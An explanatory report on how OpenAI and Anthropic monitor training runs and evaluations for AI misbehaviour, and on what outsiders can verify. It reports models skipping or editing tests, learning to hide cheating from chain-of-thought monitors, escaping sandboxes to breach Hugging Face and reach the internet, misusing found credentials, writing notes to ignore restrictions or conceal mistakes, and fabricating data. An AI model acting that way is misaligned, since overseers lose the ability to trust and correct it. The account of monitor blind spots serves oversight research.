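# How frontier AI developers monitor training runs for misbehaviour, and what outsiders can verify

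## What monitoring a training run involves

Monitoring a training run means checking what an AI model does during training for signs that it cheats, deceives or acts without permission. Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Their models attempt too many tasks, too many times, for people to read the records, so automated reviewers, usually other AI models, do most of the reading and pass a small share of the records to staff. Outsiders know about this work mainly from what the developers publish, so a statement about it may describe what a developer does, what it says it does, or what somebody outside the company has confirmed, and these can differ.

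### A coding task and a way to cheat at it

A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Most of the runs discussed here use reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make behaviour that scored well more likely. The task, its tools and its scoring rule make up an RL environment. Some scoring rules are ordinary programs, while others rely on graders, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* as language models that read the record of an attempt and score it.

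OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a simple case. The model receives a partly finished software project and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are short programs that each check whether one piece of the software works. The model is supposed to write the missing code, but in one attempt it instead added a few lines that made the testing program skip every test. A scoring rule that checks only for failed tests would reward this attempt as if the model had finished the job.

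Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing what the developer intended. It matters more in RL than a single bad answer would, because a high score makes the model more likely to repeat the trick. Misalignment is the general term for model behaviour or aims that go against what the developer intends, and it includes reward hacking, deception and unauthorised access.

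A transcript records each attempt, including the messages, the model's tool calls and their results, and the model's chain of thought (CoT), which is the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. In the test-skipping attempt, the model stated its plan in the CoT before it edited any file. Monitors read the CoT as well as the actions mainly because models can state their plans this openly. In the same March 2025 experiment, a monitor with access to both did far better than one that saw only actions. Developers also have a reason to keep the CoT out of the scoring, because a model that loses reward for admitting a trick may learn to stop admitting it. OpenAI has at times included the CoT in scoring by accident.

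### Four places to monitor

A developer can read transcripts from training runs, evaluations, internal use and customer use. During training, the model is still changing and works on tasks that the developer wrote or bought. An evaluation tests a fixed version of the model, sometimes on deliberately dangerous tasks such as breaking into a computer system. In internal use, the developer's staff give work to its models, including unreleased ones, and often give them access to the company's code and infrastructure. Customers' tasks are the most varied, but contracts and privacy commitments restrict what the developer may read.

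The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows that a claim about monitoring in one of these places implies little about the others. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's monitoring at the time centred on frontier RL runs and internal deployments of frontier models, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and did not cover every training run or other workload in which models used tools. The incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, as Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reported from OpenAI's later account. A statement in June that OpenAI monitored its frontier training runs would have been true, but it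 would not have told readers whether OpenAI monitored those evaluations.

Good evaluation results do not guarantee good behaviour in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the evaluations before deployment had not captured, and the company paused access. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that customers' requests also bring out failures that no laboratory test had anticipated. Internal use is itself biased because it reflects the habits of the developer's researchers, as OpenAI acknowledged in a December 2026 post on measuring alignment.

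The purpose of monitoring varies by setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. It runs a different version of the monitoring system for customers. That version can pause a conversation, but Diario TI noted that it does not routinely send cases to human reviewers at OpenAI.

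Developers also need to specify which models a monitoring claim covers. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, by late October 2026, OpenAI said it monitored every RL run and evaluation involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship that September. OpenAI said it monitored "most workloads" for a wider class of models, those it judged more capable than the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

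### From transcript to decision

Monitoring starts when the training software saves a full or partial transcript, which is then reviewed automatically. Reviewing every transcript with a strong model takes a lot of computing power, so developers have reason to start with a lighter check. OpenAI put the overhead of its August 2026 system at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer. These are small classifiers that check the model's internal activity, rather than its text, for warning patterns. The next layer is a language model that reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reported that transcripts from frontier RL runs skip the probes and go straight to this language model.

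The reviewer flags anything suspicious for further investigation. The investigation has to establish the context, because attacking a server may be a serious violation in one task and the assignment in another. At OpenAI, a second AI agent investigates. It can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read earlier transcripts, reconstruct the order of events and run code to check the evidence.

People then decide how to respond. Under the procedure that OpenAI set out in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Finally, OpenAI uses flags tracked across the steps of an RL run in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause it. A modification can be modest, such as when the company's researchers noticed reward hacks in the coding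 environments described above and repaired the environments.

In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to OpenAI's account in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until October 1.

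The model had already reached the internet when the alert arrived. Review after the fact can shorten an incident and inform the decision about the run, but it usually comes too late to prevent the flagged action. Blocking can prevent harm because each action the model proposes must pass a check before it is executed. However, every step waits for the check, each false alarm interrupts legitimate work, and, as OpenAI observes, the developer learns less about what the model would have done unhindered. OpenAI's training monitors run alongside the model without holding it up, and the company says that a flag neither changes the reward for an attempt nor removes the attempt from training. A developer's claim that it "monitors" its runs should therefore not be read as a claim that the monitoring stops bad actions; sandboxes and network controls have to do that.

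### Coverage, detection and false alarms

Four quantities describe how well a monitoring system works. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the monitor reads. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of misbehaviour in the monitored activity that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless monitored transcripts that it flags. Response time is the time from the misbehaviour until somebody acts on it.

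A hypothetical training run produces 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 contain misbehaviour. The monitor reads a random 90% of the transcripts (its coverage). Of the transcripts it reads, it flags 80% of those that contain misbehaviour (its detection rate) and 1% of those that don't (its false alarm rate).

| Transcripts | Not read | Read and flagged | Read, not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
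| With misbehaviour | 100 | 720 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 8,991 | 890,109 | 999,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 9,711 | 890,289 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor catches 720 cases and misses 280, because it never reads 100 of them and reads the other 180 without flagging them. It also flags 8,991 harmless transcripts, so only 720 of its 9,711 flags, about 7%, are correct. Harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones 999 to 1, so even a 1% false alarm rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

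This is why developers use several reviewers in sequence. Suppose a second reviewer examines all 9,711 flags, keeps 95% of the real cases and discards 95% of the false ones. Staff would then receive 684 real cases and about 450 false ones. Most alerts would deserve attention, but the second reviewer would miss another 36 real cases. Diario TI reported that false alarms also prevent OpenAI from keeping alerts on around the clock for every workload, and that only alerts from frontier training could wake staff at any hour.

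The assumption about the unread tenth may be wrong. If the unread transcripts came from a few unusual environments that held 300 of the 1,000 bad cases, the monitor would catch 560 instead of 720, and the developer could still truthfully report 90% coverage. In a real run, the developer also doesn't know the total number of bad cases. It can estimate how many the monitor misses by checking a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag. OpenAI does something like this with its probes, forwarding a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. But misbehaviour is rare, so such a sample contains few bad cases. In the example, 5% of the unflagged transcripts is about 44,500, and a reviewer who read them all without error would find about nine bad ones.

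Response times need the same care, because they can be measured from different starting points. The 15 minutes in the September incident are measured from the breach. OpenAI's August target of an alert within 30 minutes is measured from when its monitoring system detected the activity, so it excludes any time the activity went unnoticed.

### How much the reasoning gives away

The detection rate depends on the monitor and on how much the transcript reveals. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easy to catch. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, and measures it with 13 evaluations of three types, built from 24 environments.

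Intervention evaluations change the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and compare its behaviour with and without the change. The monitor must find evidence of the change in the CoT. Process evaluations use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as mathematical problems that can be solved only with certain theorems. Human experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where researchers can independently establish, for example, whether the model hacked its reward, and test whether the monitor can predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

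Scoring must penalise a monitor that simply flags everything. For outcome-property evaluations, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) sets out, the score is the geometric mean of sensitivity (the detection rate) and specificity (the share of harmless cases that the monitor rightly leaves alone):

g-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

The monitor in the worked example would score √(0.80 × 0.99), or about 0.89. A monitor that flagged every transcript would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so it would score 0.

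OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models, including its own and three from other developers, were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and final outputs, and models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. There were exceptions, such as one task about sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), where monitorability was very low. Reinforcement learning did not seem to reduce monitorability much, though this finding rests on two training runs.

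To study the effect of model size, the researchers trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of compute for pretraining, the stage before RL. At equal capability, a small model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, but it needed more computing power to run. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a monitorability tax. Stronger monitors also did better, and extra reasoning helped them more when they could see the model's CoT. Asking the model follow-up questions helped too, mainly because models disclosed more in their reasoning about the questions than in their answers.

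These are laboratory results, and OpenAI notes that models may recognise that they are being tested. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises another objection, to the intervention type of test. A model that gives the answer suggested by a hint might have given the same answer without it. In that case, the hint had no influence for the model's reasoning to disclose, and the monitor was correct not to flag any.

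The favourable findings of December 2025 are also out of date. OpenAI's own evaluations showed a "substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's article on the system card, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors and that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Whatever the cause, a detection rate measured on one model is poor evidence of the rate for the next.

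### What an outsider sees

Outsiders can see very little of this monitoring. They rely mostly on system cards (safety documents published with models), risk reports (periodic documents in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are), blog posts and incident notices. The developer writes all of these and chooses which transcripts and numbers to include.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour, which is a real possibility for a model whose reasoning reveals less. A reader would need the monitor's detection rate for both models to distinguish between these explanations.

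Incident notices describe individual cases in more detail. OpenAI began a voluntary series of them in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, releasing six reports. In one, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior*, a model used an access key it had found in a public code repository and made up the data it could not retrieve. OpenAI also said then that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that outside experts can examine independently. But a selection of incidents does not show how many occurred or how many the monitors missed. OpenAI published a fuller description of its monitoring system six weeks later, but Diario TI noted that even this contained no figures for detection rates.

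## OpenAI: automated review of every frontier training run

OpenAI did publish detection rates for an earlier and much simpler monitor. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes a live frontier training run in which the monitor, GPT-4o, read the transcripts of the model being trained. That model was OpenAI's most capable at the time and belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini, two of the company's early reasoning models. GPT-4o was older and weaker at both reasoning and programming, which made the result more useful because developers may have to supervise models more capable than any monitor they trust.

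### What the monitor caught in March 2025

The tasks were coding problems of the kind described above. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to look for signs of hacking or skipping the tests, and gave it no extra training. It read transcripts during the run, so staff could repair faulty environments before the run ended.

Baker and colleagues could calculate a detection rate because they knew the true number of cases for two tricks that the model discovered during the run. One trick ended the testing program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the program skip them. Both worked in nearly every environment, so training reinforced them and they spread. Both also left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find cases afterwards with a simple text search and compare the results with the monitor's flags.

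| What GPT-4o could read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks together | Flags that the search confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| CoT, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The often-repeated figures of 95% with the CoT and 60% without it are therefore accurate, but they cover only two tricks in one run. The last column probably understates how often the monitor was right, because GPT-4o was checking for any kind of cheating and the text search covered only those two tricks, so a correct flag for any other trick counted as an error.

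These two tricks were also common enough for people to notice. Staff spotted the early exits at about the same time as the monitor. The monitor found the skipped tests first, but the researchers thought staff would probably have found them soon after. It also flagged rarer tricks that worked only on particular problems, such as writing placeholder code where the tests were weak, or recovering a reference solution accidentally left in the environment. The researchers had no independent list of these rarer cases, so they could not give a detection rate. They had found few hacks that the monitor missed, but they called this evidence anecdotal and accepted that many others might have gone unnoticed.

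The 95% rate for obvious coding tricks is weak evidence about deception or unauthorised access, which may leave no standard text to search for. The comparison between the two rows is more reliable, because the same model with the same prompt did much better when it was given the reasoning.

### When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward

If a monitor can detect cheating, a developer might lower the reward for every attempt it flags. The researchers tried this on a less capable model. They told the model not to edit the unit tests but left it able to do so, and they counted an attempt as cheating if the finished code passed all the tests with the model's edits but failed the original tests.

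Under ordinary training, the model cheated more and more, because editing a test was easier than writing working code. By late in training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the model's chain of thought caught nearly all of the cheating. The monitor was the same throughout, but the chain of thought had come to describe the cheating more openly.

The researchers then trained the model with a penalty for triggering the monitor. At first, the model solved more tasks without cheating than it did under ordinary training. With further training, it learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. It still cheated less than the model trained without the penalty, according to OpenAI, but the monitor could detect almost none of the remaining cheating. In one published example, the model reasons through several innocent-looking theories about a bug, then removes the check that the test was meant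 to perform.

This kind of concealment was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers hid the model's actions from the monitor to study the effect on reasoning alone. A monitor that could see the edited test would have had a good chance of noticing the missing check. The result still matters for any developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning. OpenAI advised developers against putting strong pressure on the CoT, though it has accidentally scored the CoT itself.

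OpenAI keeps the monitor's verdict out of the reward, so an attempt that scored well by cheating still makes the model slightly more likely to cheat again, even if the monitor flagged it. The flag only helps once somebody repairs the task or its scoring rule. In the frontier run, both tricks declined steeply after staff made such repairs. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer who closes only the loopholes its monitor finds may be steering the model towards loopholes the monitor cannot find, although they had no evidence that this had happened.

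OpenAI does use the reward to discourage misbehaviour by other means. In an August 2026 post, OpenAI said it was improving its reward models, which score attempts, to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more of its training. The post does not specify whether those reward models can see the CoT, which matters a great deal in light of the 2025 experiment.

### Coding agents at work

By March 2026, OpenAI was also monitoring the coding agents its own staff used. It said that its most powerful model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed 99.9% of internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor had access to everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought and tool calls, and more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes. The remaining traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

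The monitor found agents trying to get round restrictions and upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no real cases of sabotage, scheming (pursuing a hidden aim) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It concluded that the agents were too eager to finish the task and treated restrictions as obstacles, especially when a user's request inadvertently encouraged this.

The 99.9% figure measures how much the monitor reviewed, not how much misbehaviour it detected. The only evidence OpenAI gave of detection was that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, along with other cases. Employees can report only what they notice, so OpenAI was again measuring the monitor against misbehaviour that people could already see, as it had with the two coding tricks a year earlier.

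Another problem is that the newest model monitors agents built on the same model. If it had hidden aims, it might not report a copy of itself. One of the OpenAI researchers who worked on the system accepted that collusion was a risk the company needed to measure. He said that several monitors, including older models, reviewed each transcript. He also said that the strongest models should still do most of the monitoring, because the misalignment seen so far came from a fixation on completing tasks. Relying on the strongest models is reasonable for the failures OpenAI knows about, but it offers less protection against a model that conceals its aims.

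The coverage figure is also in doubt. Diario TI reported that Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026.

### The evaluations that OpenAI did not monitor

None of this covered evaluations. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on IM1, an internal OpenAI research model, and were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. According to Diario TI, which drew on OpenAI's report of August 26, the agents coordinated on an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data.

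OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors in these evaluations, so a better monitor would not have helped. OpenAI explained that it had considered frontier RL runs and internal deployments the riskiest workloads, because they could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. But a cyber evaluation also gives a capable model tools, and it instructs the model to break into something. These evaluations looked safer only because the test environment was supposed to be isolated, and that isolation failed.

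OpenAI responded immediately by pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold when it announced these measures on August 18.

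The new rules required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. It then extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra.

### The monitoring system in October 2026

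OpenAI described the expanded system on October 29. Besides RL runs and evaluations, OpenAI said that it covered every environment in which models at Astra's level or above used tools. Its ability to alert staff varied more than its coverage, as Diario TI's account makes clear:

| Workload | Coverage that OpenAI claimed | When alerts could reach staff |
|---|---|---|
| RL runs at Astra's level or above | Every run | At any hour |
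| Evaluations at Astra's level or above | Every evaluation | Working hours |
| Staff's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | All traffic | Alerts switched off |
| Other work by models above GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most workloads | Working hours |

Whether OpenAI reviews every frontier training run depends on which models it counts as frontier. In August, it required monitoring from the level of GPT-5.6 Sol upwards. In October, it claimed "every" only from Astra upwards, and "most workloads" for the wider group that presumably includes Sol. Both statements can be true if the August requirement didn't cover the unmonitored workloads, for example because they didn't involve tools. Some training at Sol's level may also have remained outside the monitoring system.

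A model reads the transcripts of frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn, a stretch of work that ends when the agent hands back control. It also reads the transcript whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The delay before review varies because turns differ in length. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

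In October, OpenAI sent these transcripts directly to the reviewing model, whereas in the August design activation probes first screened all the text a model produced. Where the probes still came first in October, OpenAI was assessing whether they could detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

Once the reviewer flags a transcript, two kinds of agent investigate it. A security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, such as an agent that has left its sandbox. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger, and alignment reviewers compare reports across cases to find recurring patterns. For RL runs, evaluations and internal Codex use, the security investigator also checks the transcript against network logs and other system records before deciding whether to alert a person. A connection to an outside server should appear in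 the network log even if the model left its intention out of its reasoning.

The most urgent alerts go to members of the security and training teams, usually within 15 minutes of the first alert. Responders then examine the affected systems and contain the incident. Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically. OpenAI was also working on a safeguard to enforce its 30-minute rule by automatically pausing the activity if nobody had dismissed a critical alert in that time. Until that safeguard is in place, the rule depends partly on someone being there to apply it.

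The most surprising entry in the table is internal Codex use, where agents work with OpenAI's own code and alerts are switched off. OpenAI said in March that serious cases from internal coding traffic went to human review within 30 minutes. Without alerts, the system may still queue a case for review that quickly, but it doesn't notify anyone.

OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It also audits current traffic and has testers try to defeat the system. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI acknowledged was partly because it had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. OpenAI did not give the detection rates, so readers can't tell whether the Sol monitors caught nearly every case or only half. The outside review by METR and Redwood doesn't answer this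 either, because they tested the version in use until July 21, before the expansion.

### A replayed incident and a real escape

OpenAI gave two results in support of the new system. For the first, it ran the new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face agents' recorded behaviour. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene. The timings are the company's own, and Diario TI noted that no independent validation of the replay had been published.

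The replay is good evidence that the missing coverage mattered, because monitors of this kind could have recognised the escape from the agents' transcripts if anyone had been running them. It is much weaker evidence that the system will catch the next incident. OpenAI expanded the system in response to this attack and knew what the agents had done, so it would have been surprising if the monitors had missed it.

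The replay also does not show whether anyone would have responded in time. The attack began in an evaluation, and under the October arrangements alerts from evaluations reach staff only during working hours. Staff who saw a Tuesday evening alert on Wednesday morning would still have most of a day to act, but after a Friday evening alert the 30 hours would run out before Monday, unless the system had automatically paused the evaluation.

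The September escape to the internet is better evidence because it happened in live training, where the monitors had to work without hindsight. The model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. The alert took 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, though both figures are again OpenAI's own. The quick human response is consistent with the rule that alerts from frontier training can reach somebody at any hour. Business Today added that the team could investigate while the run was still in progress.

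However, one detection does not show how often monitors catch escapes. OpenAI could report this escape because a monitor caught it, and an escape that no monitor caught might never become public. The incident also shows that containment remained unreliable after the summer's repairs. In August, OpenAI had announced stronger network isolation, designed so that a single compromise would not give a model internet access, but a few weeks later a model in training reached the internet.

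OpenAI used the pause that followed to strengthen its containment, and by November it had concluded that frontier training should run without live internet access. It described sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of this system or to contact agents they should be isolated from.

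### What OpenAI does with the flags

Incidents like these are rare, and monitoring mostly produces counts of flagged behaviour. If flags for deception became more frequent during an RL run, for example, researchers could use the rise to help find the tasks that rewarded it. OpenAI considers such counts when making decisions about a run, but its account doesn't describe changing any run because a count was rising. The clearest examples of a response are the environments it repaired in 2025 and the pause in September 2026, which followed a single breach.

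OpenAI's six misalignment reports of September 2026 describe cases from about six months of training and evaluating new models. In one case, agents that could not find certain files used an internal code repository as a message board to ask other agents for them. In another, a model wrote itself notes telling it to ignore its restrictions, and OpenAI found at least 27 such notes, according to Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data*. Without the total number of notes, it is unclear what share these represent.

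OpenAI also published rates for one case. During a long task, a model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. In the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of these summaries included instructions to conceal mistakes from the user, make up missing data and hide inconsistencies between versions of source material. Such an instruction can influence everything the model does afterwards, because the summary replaces the earlier record. OpenAI reported that the rate of summaries containing instructions to hide mistakes was 2.15% in Sol's training and 0.27% in GPT-6 Astra's.

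These rates are more informative than a selection of striking examples. The 2.15% rate means that about one summary in 47 contained such an instruction, so Sol's training repeatedly produced the behaviour. The later rate of 0.27%, or about one in 370, is roughly an eighth of that.

However, part of the fall could reflect poorer detection, as with Astra's lower count of flags in the coding simulation. Suppose the company caught 90% of these summaries in Sol's training but only 45% in Astra's. The true rates would then be about 2.4% and 0.6%, a fourfold improvement instead of an eightfold one. For poorer detection to explain the entire fall, the detection rate would have to have fallen eightfold, for example from 80% to 10%. A loss that severe seems unlikely for instructions that a model has to write down to follow later, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

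The rates also do not show what caused the improvement. OpenAI may have corrected the behaviour, or Astra may have trained on a different mix of tasks with fewer occasions for it. The rates describe models in training, so they do not estimate how often customers encountered hidden mistakes. Because the transcripts stay inside OpenAI, outsiders cannot recount the summaries or check how the company classified them.

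There is a serious possibility that detection is getting worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI acknowledges several of these problems: its monitors may miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and changes in users and tasks make models harder to compare. To make comparisons fairer, OpenAI has different models continue the same past conversations, with personal details removed, while another model simulates any tool responses. The models may behave differently if they detect inconsistencies in the simulation.

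OpenAI also uses auditing agents to find failures too rare to turn up in ordinary monitoring. These agents repeatedly alter a task to see whether a model will misbehave. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI uses this evidence of what a model can be led to do, along with evidence from monitoring of what it did on the tasks it was given, in its decisions about training and release.

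By November 2026, OpenAI had begun to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by staff, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability both during training and before release, and has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees them through a committee of its board.

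## Anthropic: review of training transcripts and training environments

Anthropic's broadest claim about monitoring its training covers RL environments, while OpenAI's covers runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tools that grew from a handful of classifiers into "an automated review of all environments before and during training runs". Inspecting a task and its scoring rule can reveal a flaw before training starts, whereas reading transcripts alone can reveal it only after a model has exploited it.

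A developer can review every environment and still miss rare misbehaviour if it reads only a sample of the transcripts from each. Suppose a model attempts a task many thousands of times and exploits a flaw in one attempt out of 1,000. A reviewer that reads 200 attempts chosen at random has an 18% chance of seeing the exploit. If the model exploits the flaw in one attempt out of 20, the reviewer is almost certain to see it. Sampling therefore works well for exploits that training has already reinforced and made common, but it often misses rare ones. Anthropic's post gives no figure for how many transcripts its tools read in each environment.

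### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

Anthropic says its tools for catching bad habits during RL date from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. The company did not detect that model's tendency to reward hack until late in training. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) compiles the reward hacking figures from Anthropic's system cards, starting with Sonnet 3.7. But such figures can come from tests of a finished model, so they do not establish that anyone reviewed its training records.

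Anthropic's early risk reports dealt mainly with monitoring how its own staff used its models. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) listed informal observation by staff, automatic review of their work with Claude Code (its coding agent), and checks on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. It put evidence from training under a separate heading, together with reward hacking. Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and its general Risk Report, both from February 2026, also focused on internal use when describing monitoring.

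That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a more capable class of models, included a part headed "Offline monitoring during training and evaluations". Offline monitors read transcripts after the activity is over. The system card for the same model was more specific. According to the web page *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with recursive-summarisation tools, which condense transcripts and then condense the summaries. Anthropic had therefore clearly stated in public by April 2026 that it reviewed training transcripts. It had started doing so earlier, since in February it had already acted on what it saw in that model's training.

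Summaries of this kind are good at showing what a model does often, but they can miss a single bad act among thousands of ordinary ones. They can also reveal tricks that a reviewer would miss by looking only at the finished work. In one case from the system card, the model ran the same code repeatedly until it got a favourable measurement, and described this in its notes as "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement".

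Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a much longer appendix on monitoring, but most of it again concerns internal use. Less than a page covers offline monitoring during training and evaluations. The appendix separately covers measures that block actions, and it lists sandboxing for training and evaluations but blocking classifiers only for internal deployments.

According to the blog rud.is (2026), the report names the monitoring models, gives the sampling rates for internal traffic, and puts the number of cases sent to human reviewers at about 50 a week. These rates do not describe training runs, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's claim to monitor every RL run at Astra's level. Rud.is also noted that Anthropic left weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version. Anthropic had good reason to withhold them, since a published list could help a model or an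 attacker avoid the monitors, but outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. In the February report, Anthropic had redacted an entire appendix, including its title.

Anthropic later said more plainly that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

The August report covers the period up to July 15 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*), so it describes the monitoring in place before Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside systems. Even so, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also warned that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe. Kumari explained in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails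 as models grow more capable* that this would weaken confidence that models cannot exploit gaps in monitoring.

Anthropic itself disclosed one such gap, although it concerned misuse by people, not misbehaviour by a model. Its classifiers meant to prevent help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, and Anthropic did not notice for most of a year. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took such admissions as a moderately good sign, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Outsiders have little means of testing that assumption. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the misalignment argument from the internal report alone, though Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

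### Three days undone and a month's freeze

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The habit had spread from environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. The model had also learned to load its answers with disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty.

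Repairing the environments alone would have stopped training from reinforcing these habits, but the model would have kept what it had already learned. Anthropic therefore went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments before resuming training. This is a clearer example of monitoring changing a training run than any OpenAI has given with its counts of flagged behaviour. Rolling back after three days loses three days of training, but a developer that finds the problem late, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 3.7, must either discard far more work or try to train the habit away.

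In its account, Anthropic does not say whether an automated monitor or a member of staff first noticed the notes. The episode is good evidence that someone was watching the run closely enough to act, but it provides little evidence about how well the automated tools performed.

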